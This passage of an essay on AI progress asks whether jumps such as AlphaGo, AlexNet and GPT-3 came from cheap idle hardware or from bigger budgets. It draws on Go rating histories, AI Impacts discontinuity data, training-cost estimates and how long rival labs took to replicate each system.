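### Go programs before AlphaGo

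Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. Stones here are the extra ones the weaker player places before the game starts, and each roughly makes up for one amateur rank. Progress was uneven: in a series of matches against strong young players that ended in 2000, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't fall in three other years.

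Go programs improved faster for a while after Monte Carlo search arrived in 2006. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the program Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, a forum thread from spring 2012, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years. That was too optimistic. In *Go-bot, Go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years, and Zen reached 7 dan only briefly, in January 2016.

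Matches against professionals of the highest rank, 9 dan, show the same plateau. These wins come from Nick Wedd's list on computer-go.info:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2011 | Pachi | Chun-Hsun Chou | 7 stones |
| December 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei | 6 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones |
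| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | none |

AI Impacts did not measure Go, but we can apply its formula. AlphaGo improved on the March 2012 record by four stones in four years, which matches the trend of one stone a year, so the discontinuity is zero. If we count from DolBaram's win in March 2015, the same four stones took one year, a discontinuity of three years. AlphaGo's four wins in five games also suggest a lead of about 240 Elo points, or one more rank, which would add another year. Even so, AlphaGo was no more than a few years ahead of the long-run trend, and part of the apparent jump made up for three years in which programs had not improved.

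The handicaps are a rough measure, because event organisers chose them and a program may have been able to win with fewer stones. However, Cho gave Crazy Stone three stones and won on the same day that he gave DolBaram four and lost, so four was probably about right. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the machines also varied widely, from dual-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to AlphaGo's cluster.

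### What people forecast

The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted that Go programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage points out that this prediction was only one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that the milestone was still a decade or more away. The former Scottish chess champion who wrote HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* had been telling people for years that it would take until about 2035.

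Brundage thinks Coulom's remark doesn't show that experts in general expected a long wait. Nobody had surveyed them carefully, and in early 2015 the game researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage the wait would be five years at most. But Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Brundage notes that if Yamashita had repeated the exercise a year before AlphaGo, the slowdown would probably have led him to predict a later date.

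*How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message from Hearn to a mailing list for Go programmers, gives one of the most pessimistic estimates, 32 years until a program beats any professional without a handicap. Hearn assumed that Monte Carlo methods wouldn't improve, and thought better algorithms might shorten the wait by a decade. Because of that assumption, the estimate gives a rough idea of how slowly faster computers alone would have closed the gap. AlphaGo looks much further ahead of the earlier trend by this estimate than by Yamashita's extrapolation.

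*Trends and Observations in Computer Go* compares this history with chess. In 1989 Feng-hsiung Hsu plotted the strength of chess computers against their speed to predict what it would take to beat the world champion. He then helped build Deep Blue. Monte Carlo search made a similar plot possible for Go, but in 2006 programs were so far behind the best humans that nobody would have drawn one.

### Adjusting for hardware

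Brundage argued that the trend came from small teams with modest machines, so we should expect a large group with a large cluster to beat it. The trend was a gain of about one rank a year, or about 230 Elo points on DeepMind's scale.

| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone (Elo) | Years at one rank a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 176 GPUs, as used against Fan Hui | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| One machine with eight GPUs | 961 | 4.2 |
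| 176 GPUs, if Crazy Stone had as many CPUs (a crude estimate) | about 900 | 3.9 |
| One GPU | 252 | 1.1 |

The last row fits Brundage's view that AlphaGo was not much ahead on comparable hardware. But the trend also needs adjusting, because the earlier programs had been getting faster machines too. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for about half of their progress, so with fixed hardware they would have gained only half a rank a year, and the last two rows would become 7.8 and 2.2 years. Adjusting for hardware can therefore make AlphaGo's jump larger, depending on how much the older programs would have gained from the same machines.

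Grace's figure of one half also averages over very different periods. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, because they had no good way to use it.

### Translation, language models, code and images

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers only two AI trends, chess and ImageNet. For the other systems, we can make only rough estimates from the benchmark scores in the sections above.

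The English-to-French *translation* scores begin in 2014, so they don't show how fast phrase-based systems had been improving. Grace includes a comparison of systems that entered an American translation contest in both 2008 and 2009. Most improved, but one year of progress in Arabic and Chinese is too little for a baseline. Grace also quotes a correspondent who heard from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that translation researchers were seeing steadily diminishing returns, and that a colleague considered two extra BLEU points really hard to get. By that standard, the record rose fast between 2014 and 2016, from 37.0 to 40.35, though not in one jump, since the first neural system scored below the record.

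For *language models*, we can measure the jump on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word. GPT-2 scored 63.2% in February 2019, and another system had raised the record to 68.0% by the time GPT-3 appeared fifteen months later. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them. At the earlier pace, the first gain would have taken at most about two years and the second at most about five. This baseline also has only two points, so it is no more reliable than ImageNet's. GPT-3 didn't beat the best earlier systems on the CoQA and Natural Questions tests, so AI Impacts' method would find no jump there.

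The size of a jump also depends on whether progress is plotted against time or compute. GPT-3's loss fell almost exactly as far as the scaling laws predicted for its training compute, so it is on trend when plotted against compute. Any departure from the trend over time came from the sudden growth in compute.

*Code* has no usable earlier series of scores because HumanEval was new. Testing older models on it doesn't help much. The 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored zero, and when the earlier rate of progress is close to zero, almost any success counts as an enormous discontinuity.

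*Image generation* has the longest series of the four, the FID scores on MS-COCO, where lower is better. The record fell from 35.49 in 2017 to 21.42 in 2020, or 4.7 points a year. DALL-E's score in January 2021 was close to the trend by the more favourable figure, 17.89, and well behind it by OpenAI's later figure. The largest departure came from XMC-GAN, whose score of 9.33 was 1.6 years ahead of the linear trend and about four years ahead of an exponential one. People's ratings disagreed with FID, so DALL-E's score is only weak evidence that it made no jump in quality.

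### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from building height to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such discontinuity. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of short messages.

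AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is roughly an upper limit for technologies in general. Many of the trends also cover centuries. On average, each had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. None of the AI jumps measured above comes near a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, but most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, and progress on them is so fast that a jump of that size may not be possible.

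Chess has a longer record than most AI benchmarks, and AI Impacts found no jump in the best programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A smaller jump came in 2008, when the Swedish rating list moved to faster computers. The programs on it gained an average of 120 Elo points, which is more than two years of progress at the usual 50 points a year.

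A jump may also mark the start of faster growth, as seems to have happened with AlexNet. The maximum temperature at which materials superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until a new compound in 1987 put it 140 years ahead of trend. After that, the maximum rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

### Pauses followed by catch-up

Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for a pattern closer to an overhang, in which steady progress pauses and then fast growth returns it to the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from the AI Impacts case studies and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record costs and production, and found no good example. To count, the pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up had to come from inputs that had kept improving during the pause.

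The land speed record was the closest case. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, which began two years of very fast gains. These gains didn't quite reach the old trend line, and another pause followed. Heninger notes that few people put money into the record, and that someone might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

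Heninger excluded optical fibre because the pause in its growth had an internal cause, although its graph looks even more like an overhang. The amount of data that fibres could carry over a given distance grew steadily, paused, and then grew rapidly back to the trend. Most new generations of fibre needed one major change, but the delayed one needed three to work together. Heninger also excluded particle accelerators, where growth slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when engineers found a new one.

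The excluded cases are the relevant ones for AlexNet and AlphaGo, because researchers lacked a workable combination of methods and hardware, much as fibre engineers lacked a combination of three improvements. Heninger's result is therefore evidence about what would follow a ban on AI development, but it provides little evidence about whether resources can build up because a method is missing.

His explanations for the lack of examples don't apply here either. He suggests, for example, that governments rarely lift bans completely, and that investors and skilled workers leave a banned field. In the years before AlphaGo, Go programming wasn't banned, and programmers kept working on it. The land speed record resembles these cases in one way, because jet engines, like graphics chips, had been improved for another industry.

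Heninger also observed that discontinuities in technology more often follow accelerating growth than a pause. ImageNet doesn't fit that pattern, because conventional methods made no progress in the year before AlexNet won. Go had a pause and then accelerating growth. The programs' ranks hardly moved between 2012 and 2015, then rose quickly in the last few months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

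## Cheaper resources or larger budgets: what paid for each jump

Training compute equals the money spent on a training run multiplied by what each dollar buys:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Growth in compute therefore comes partly from lower prices and partly from higher spending. The shares below are measured on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase counts equally. If the overhang model is right, lower prices should account for most of the growth.

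### The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero had used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out what this meant for costs. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but more recent data suggested every 12 years. Over the five years between the two systems, cheaper hardware therefore explains a factor of between

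10^(5/12) ≈ 2.6 and 10^(5/4) ≈ 18

which leaves a factor of about 17,000 to 115,000 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, falling prices account for only 8% to 23% of the growth.

"Everything else" means more chips, longer runs and better use of the chips. DeepMind didn't say how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates this from the time each move took. Its assumptions imply about 5,700 of Google's TPU chips for the 40-day run. AlexNet trained on two gaming cards for five and a half days. The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero therefore came from roughly 2,800 times as many chips, running seven times as long, with each chip doing 15 times as much work per second.

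OpenAI's post similarly credits custom chips with part of the growth in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but mainly credits researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most large results used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. Using thousands of chips became worthwhile only after 2016, through methods such as training on very large batches of examples and AlphaGo Zero's combination of search and self-play.

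Some of what looks like the result of extra spending therefore came from better methods. In 2013, a group with a thousand times AlexNet's budget could have bought the GPUs but would have struggled to train a single network across them. Large companies already had big data centres, so for a few years they had something like an overhang of chips that nobody knew how to use together.

OpenAI later added older systems to the chart, going back to 1959. Until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. This suggests that budgets for training runs hardly grew in that half century, though the older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

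### What critics made of the trend

Carey mainly argued that the trend would soon become unaffordable. Because compute was growing tenfold a year and prices were falling much more slowly, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six years.

OpenAI saw the data as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that it could easily support the opposite conclusion. *On AI and Compute* summarises the reasoning: we already knew how much AI had improved, so learning that the improvement took 300,000 times as much compute should lower our estimate of what more compute will achieve. The post responds that we can't measure AI's abilities very precisely, so the compute figures might also mean that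 progress had been greater than it looked.

The trend broke soon after OpenAI published it. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, but less than one between 2018 and 2021. By then, staying on the trend would have taken about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 used.

The 300,000-fold figure fairly compares two systems, but its endpoint, AlphaGo Zero, also makes it a poor guide to how fast compute was growing across the field. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master from its compute trend because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Most of the compute for both systems went into playing games to produce training data.

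### Do other figures give the same split?

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, so it depends much less on AlphaGo Zero. It puts growth in compute at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of five) and growth in operations per dollar at 0.12 (a factor of 1.3), which implies that spending grew by 0.58 orders of magnitude a year. Fitting a line to the estimated cost of each system gives 0.51.

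Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year, which is close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measures for AI chips since 2023.

| Period | Growth in compute | From cheaper computing | From spending and better use | Share due to price (log scale) |
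| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 300,000 | 3 to 18 | 17,000 to 115,000 | 8% to 23% |
| Notable systems, 2010 to 2022, per year | 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 17% |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 250 | 1.4 | 180 | 6% |
| Leading language models since 2020, per year | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 22% |

The GPT-3 row uses Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar double every 2.45 years. In every row, falling prices account for less than a quarter of the growth.

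The growth rate for spending is less certain than the table suggests. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 across 41 models whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models came out. The rate rises to about threefold a year if they leave out models trained on TPUs, whose cost they had to guess because Google doesn't sell them.

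These figures describe growth between systems, but an overhang is a surplus that exists before a system arrives. Even if spending drove most of the growth after AlexNet, AlexNet's own jump may have come entirely from cheap chips. To find out, we need to know what each system cost.

### What each system cost

Every dollar figure in this table is an estimate of the computing for the final training run.

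| System | Training hardware | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012), one network | 2 gaming cards, 5 to 6 days | $9* |
| AlphaGo (2015) | 50 GPUs, about four weeks | $10,000* |
| Google's translation system (2016), public data | 96 GPUs, nine days | $4,000* |
| Google's translation system, production version | not published | $300,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), 40-day run | about 5,700 TPUs (estimate) | $1.5 million to $35 million |
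| GPT-2 (2019) | not published | $4,000* |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 500 GPU-years (estimate) | $0.7 million to $5 million |
| Codex (2021), code training only | not published | $12,000* |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | 150,000 GPU-hours | $110,000* |

The figures with an asterisk are rough calculations using Epoch AI's method, which assumes hardware lasts two years and charges each training run for the share of that time it uses. The figures for AlexNet, GPT-2 and Codex start from Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-3, $700,000 for 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020. Adjusting for price changes gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per dollar in 2012, so AlexNet's 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations cost about $9. As a check, if the two cards cost $500 each, using them for five and a half days out of two years comes to $7.50.

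For the other three, the cost is the GPU time, measured in GPU working lives, multiplied by the price of a chip. AlphaGo's three training runs took 1,450 GPU-days, which is about two GPUs' working lives, or $10,000 at $5,000 per GPU. Stable Diffusion's model card gives 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs, which cost about $12,500 each in 2022.

These estimates are probably too low. Cottier and colleagues' ratios imply that adding servers and networking doubles the cost of the chips alone. Epoch AI guesses that true costs are about twice the estimates it makes from actual hardware prices, but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to ten times those estimates. But the costs in the table run from $9 to millions of dollars, so even a tenfold error would leave the cheap systems far below the expensive ones.

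The $300,000 figure for Google's production translator is especially uncertain. Google didn't say how much compute the production version took, so OpenAI estimated it by multiplying the compute for the public-data version by about 32, a compromise between 10 and 100.

Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost vary widely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate of $1.5 million is based on average GPU prices. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that an outsider renting the TPUs at Google's public rate of $6.50 an hour would have paid $35 million for the 40-day run and $3 million for the three-day run. Carey guesses that Google's internal costs were a tenth of the public rate, which would put the final run at about $3 million, or up to $10 million with the experiments before it. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also mentioned $35 million, but that was for hardware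 that DeepMind used for other projects too.

Buying hardware costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used up about $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but that buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. At $5,000 each, AlphaGo's 50 training GPUs would have cost $250,000, and the 176 it used against Fan Hui would have cost $880,000, more than the individuals and small groups who wrote most Go programs could afford. Google already had the machines, so a month of training cost it little.

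Staff probably cost DeepMind much more than AlphaGo's final training runs. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assume for AI researchers in more recent years, its team of 15 to 20 would have cost $5 million or more a year. Staff made up between 29% and 49% of development costs for the four large language models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. People and data take up most of the budget when computing is as cheap as it was for AlexNet, whose $9 computing bill leaves out Krizhevsky's year of work and the tens of thousands of people who labelled ImageNet.

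### Jones's forecast of much larger models

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that the next jump could come very quickly. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. They could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger, and Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects within months.

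Jones also thought that the computing could be much cheaper. His $5 million estimate assumed GPUs at $10,000 each and ignored their special circuits for matrix arithmetic. Those assumptions gave a price of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day (a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). A $1,000 gaming card running at its full advertised speed would reduce this to $25. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so it would have cost $90,000 at that price. But Jones suspected that other bottlenecks made this impossible, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

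He considered several obstacles to a larger model. Connecting 500 GPUs was already hard, and connecting 500,000 might require new algorithms. GPT-3's compute equalled about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies attempting models 100 times larger would buy up the whole supply. The scaling laws were also expected to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, only about three times GPT-3's compute. Gwern Branwen replied that this limit was very vague and that GPT-3's longer passages of text had probably raised it.

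Nine months later, nobody had announced a model with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that he had wrongly assumed others would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He still believed much larger budgets were possible, but persuading the people who controlled them was harder than he had thought.

Jones was right about what companies could afford, but they took longer to spend it than Jones predicted. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, a 100-fold increase takes nearly three years and so would have come in spring 2023, about when GPT-4 appeared. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing a model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in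 all of 2023.

### Why Google didn't build GPT-3 first

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and the company had far more money than OpenAI. One reader of Jones's post asked what had stopped Google from training such a model already.

Branwen thought OpenAI's rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily, but they didn't believe in scaling and lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his view, Google Brain was too practical to gamble on it, while DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a model. OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind on those terms, so it bet that simple methods would keep improving with size.

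AlphaGo Zero's cost supports part of this. By Epoch AI's method, training it cost about twice as much as training GPT-3 ($1.5 million against $0.7 million), and no system in Epoch AI's data cost more for about four years. So DeepMind was willing to pay for a large training run when it trusted the method. Branwen wrote that both Google groups had moved a long way towards scaling in the two years after May 2020, as we'd expect if doubt about scaling had been the obstacle.

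Other readers offered more ordinary reasons. One suggested that researchers may have to train a model with 100 billion parameters to learn how to train one with a trillion. Another saw no use for GPT-3 at Google, since it would probably cost much more to run than Gmail's text prediction without being much more useful. A third pointed out that Google had taken only half a year to build T5, which was about eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size mattered. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google didn't believe in scaling.

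It was also reasonable to doubt GPT-3's approach at the time, because the benchmark results were disappointing, as Branwen recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Companies that waited for better evidence before spending 100 times as much weren't necessarily timid. Epoch AI argues that investors generally prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step, because overestimating the returns on a 1,000-fold increase would be very expensive.

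### Does unspent money count as a stock?

In Jones's argument, the main unused resource is money, which is comparable to a stock of hardware only if its owner can quickly turn it into computing. Epoch AI estimates that companies can do this almost immediately with budgets below about $30 million, because they can rent the chips. Buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year, and spending $10 billion to $30 billion takes two or three years because it requires very large data centres and power plants. These estimates describe a recent market, and the supply of chips was much smaller in 2020.

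A company that wanted to build GPT-3 in 2019 could have rented or reassigned existing chips. For a model 100 times larger, much of the hardware didn't exist yet. A larger budget can't produce the sudden jump that the overhang model describes if the company has to wait for factories and data centres.

Even for smaller sums, it seems better not to count money as a resource stock. Using gaming chips and web text for AI took little or nothing from their original users, whereas money spent on GPT-3 could not be spent on something else. If a company's whole budget counted as idle, any project it had declined to fund would be an overhang, and by definition no jump could be explained by a larger budget.

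AlexNet is arguably the clearest case of an advance that depended on cheap hardware. GPT-2 and the code training for Codex also cost little by the standards of an AI company, though Codex started from a model whose text training had cost perhaps another $50,000. Stable Diffusion cost more, but still far less than GPT-3.

AlphaGo and Google's translation system fall in between. Their final training runs were fairly cheap for a company that already had the chips, but outsiders would have had to buy or rent a cluster. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 depended most on willingness to spend.

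## How quickly others repeated each breakthrough

Replication lag is the time until an independent system matches a breakthrough. It should be short for AlexNet, which a student could afford to repeat, and longer for GPT-3, which few organisations could have paid to repeat. Rich companies should be the first to match GPT-3.

### Three ways of catching up

A lab can match a result well before it announces its model. Within months of GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a better language model, but it didn't tell the public until a year later. An open release, which lets others download the trained parameters (the *weights*), may come much later or never.

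Wide adoption can come months after a replication is released. Boris Dayma and other volunteers released DALL-E Mini, a small and much weaker imitation of DALL-E, in July 2021, but it became famous only in June 2022, when people shared its pictures widely on social media.

The lags below run from publication or announcement, rounded to the nearest month:

| Breakthrough | First comparable system | Lag (months) | First comparable open release | Lag (months) |
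| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, October 2012 | Nine ImageNet teams, November 2013 | 13 | Berkeley's DeCAF, October 2013 (slightly weaker) | 12 |
| AlphaGo, January 2016 | Tencent's Fine Art, March 2017 | 14 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 27 |
| Google's neural translation, September 2016 | Facebook, May 2017 | 7 | Facebook, May 2017 | 7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 |
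| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 |
| DALL-E, January 2021 | CogView, May 2021 | 5 | CogView, 2021 | under 12 |
| Codex, July 2021 | Salesforce's CodeGen, March 2022 | 9 | CodeGen, March 2022 | 9 |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Google's Imagen, May 2022 | 2 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 5 |
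| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |

"Comparable" is a loose standard. ELF OpenGo never played AlphaGo Zero, for example, and CogView's claim to match DALL-E rests on automatic scores.

### Images: many followers, some of them alone

The 13-month lag before others repeated AlexNet's result is an upper limit, because the ImageNet contest took place only once a year. At the next contest, nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, according to the results in Russakovsky and colleagues. Two of those nine entries list only one person, including the winning entry by Matthew Zeiler of the start-up Clarifai, which had an error rate of 11.7%.

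Established groups switched methods just as fast. The University of Amsterdam's error rate fell from 29.6% in 2012 to 14.3% in 2013, and Oxford's fell from 27.0% to 15.2%. Twenty-four teams entered the contest in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and most used convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used them. Oxford came second in classification that year with networks of up to 19 layers. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) announced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that they had released their two best networks to the public.

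We would expect this if only the method had been scarce. The photographs were free, the graphics cards were sold in shops, and Krizhevsky had published his GPU code.

### Go: one design, two budgets

DeepZenGo, a version of the Japanese program Zen with neural networks, won one of three even games against Chikun Cho in November 2016. The year before, Cho had lost to a program that he gave a four-stone handicap. Fine Art, from the internet company Tencent, won a computer tournament in Tokyo in March 2017 and then beat the professional Ryo Ichiriki without a handicap. It therefore took over a year for anyone else to reach roughly the level at which AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and the company that did so was one of the richest in China.

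AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner comparison because several groups rebuilt the same published design with very different resources. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Facebook's ELF OpenGo became superhuman after two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. That is 28,000 GPU-days, about 19 times what AlphaGo's three training runs took. Leela Zero, which the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started within days of DeepMind's publication, relied on volunteers' GPUs. It trained for years, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Tencent built a third version, PhoenixGo, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that its trained network is also available.

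Facebook and the volunteers both had access to the published method, so the difference in speed came mostly from hardware. But the advantage of a large budget didn't last. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* introduced KataGo, which improved on AlphaGo Zero's training and learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. That efficiency would reduce ELF OpenGo's 28,000 GPU-days to about 560, which a small group could manage.

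### Translation, code and pictures: followers who had already started

The translation company Systran presented neural systems in October 2016, a few weeks after Google published, and Microsoft switched ten languages to neural translation that November. Both companies were working from the same earlier research on attention as Google, and neither could have built a service so quickly from Google's description. In May 2017 Facebook released a network with a different design that slightly beat Google's scores on public tests, and by August it had moved all its translation to neural networks. DeepL opened its translation service that month. Its founders had run Linguee, a search engine for translated sentences, so they had their own large stock of parallel text.

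Google announced Imagen less than two months after DALL-E 2, which also implies that Google was already working on it when DALL-E 2 came out. Stable Diffusion took longer, but it was a comparable image generator that people could run on their own computers.

For code, DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, seven months after Codex. AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, but it is difficult to compare with Codex because contest problems are much harder than those in HumanEval, the test OpenAI used for Codex. Salesforce's CodeGen, which anyone could download, solved 29.3% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, against 28.8% for Codex. StarCoder, from a collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, did not follow until May 2023. It was trained only on code whose licences permitted reuse, so its date is weak evidence of how hard Codex was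 to copy.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists at Brown University, trained their own version on donated cloud computing and released it in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan later said a high-school student could do the same with NVIDIA's open training software and enough money.

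GPT-3 was much harder to repeat. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most detailed study of how others caught up. Ben Cottier, who worked on it mostly in 2022, compared nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token), was trained to predict text, and used at least 10²³ FLOP in training. A replication had to have the same architecture as the original, be trained from scratch, and score within 2% of it.

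By this standard, the first successful replication was OPT-175B, after 23 months. It only just qualified, since it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the 14 tests used for both. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3. Its GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and performed worse, even though a cloud company had donated the computing.

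Other organisations built similar models without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly:

| Model | Organisation | Announced | Comparison with GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese research institutes | April 2021 | More parameters, about a sixth of the compute, probably weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | More parameters, trained mainly on Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | Similar size |
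| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Better overall |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Slightly weaker |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and academic partners | July 2022 | Similar size, weights open to anyone |

In a July 2020 comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern Branwen suggested watching whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" took up scaling. Branwen's list of these included Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind, Facebook and EleutherAI. None of the first three organisations to announce a model of GPT-3's size was on the list.

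Gopher's lag behind GPT-3 depends on which dates we compare. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but the gap between the two publications was 19 months. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, so the technical gap between the companies was perhaps eleven months.

### What held the followers back

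According to Cottier, the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by engineering skill. Data and ideas mattered much less, because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public. He was 85% confident that, two years after GPT-3, no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly built such a model on its own. Every known model of this kind came from a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company. For example, French public agencies paid for BLOOM's computing, but Hugging Face did much of the work.

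Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that a group with a total computing budget of $2 million would need the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories to replicate GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, it could afford more failed runs, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models would be enough.

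Waiting also made replication cheaper. The final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, by Cottier's estimates, mainly because Meta used a newer generation of GPUs. The budget explanation predicts this pattern, in which followers arrive as prices fall.

Google and DeepMind already had the hardware, data and engineers to move faster, but Cottier concluded that before GPT-3 they had not appreciated how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Among the things that sped up later models, he ranked publicity about GPT-3 first, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools. He guessed that without OpenAI's publications it would have taken another six months, within a range of one to 18 months, for anyone else to discover a similar model or the scaling laws behind it.

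Cottier warns that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, and that all his cases come from one narrow field. Still, the conclusion about compute doesn't depend on exact numbers, because we can see who built the models.

### Does a short lag indicate an idle stock?

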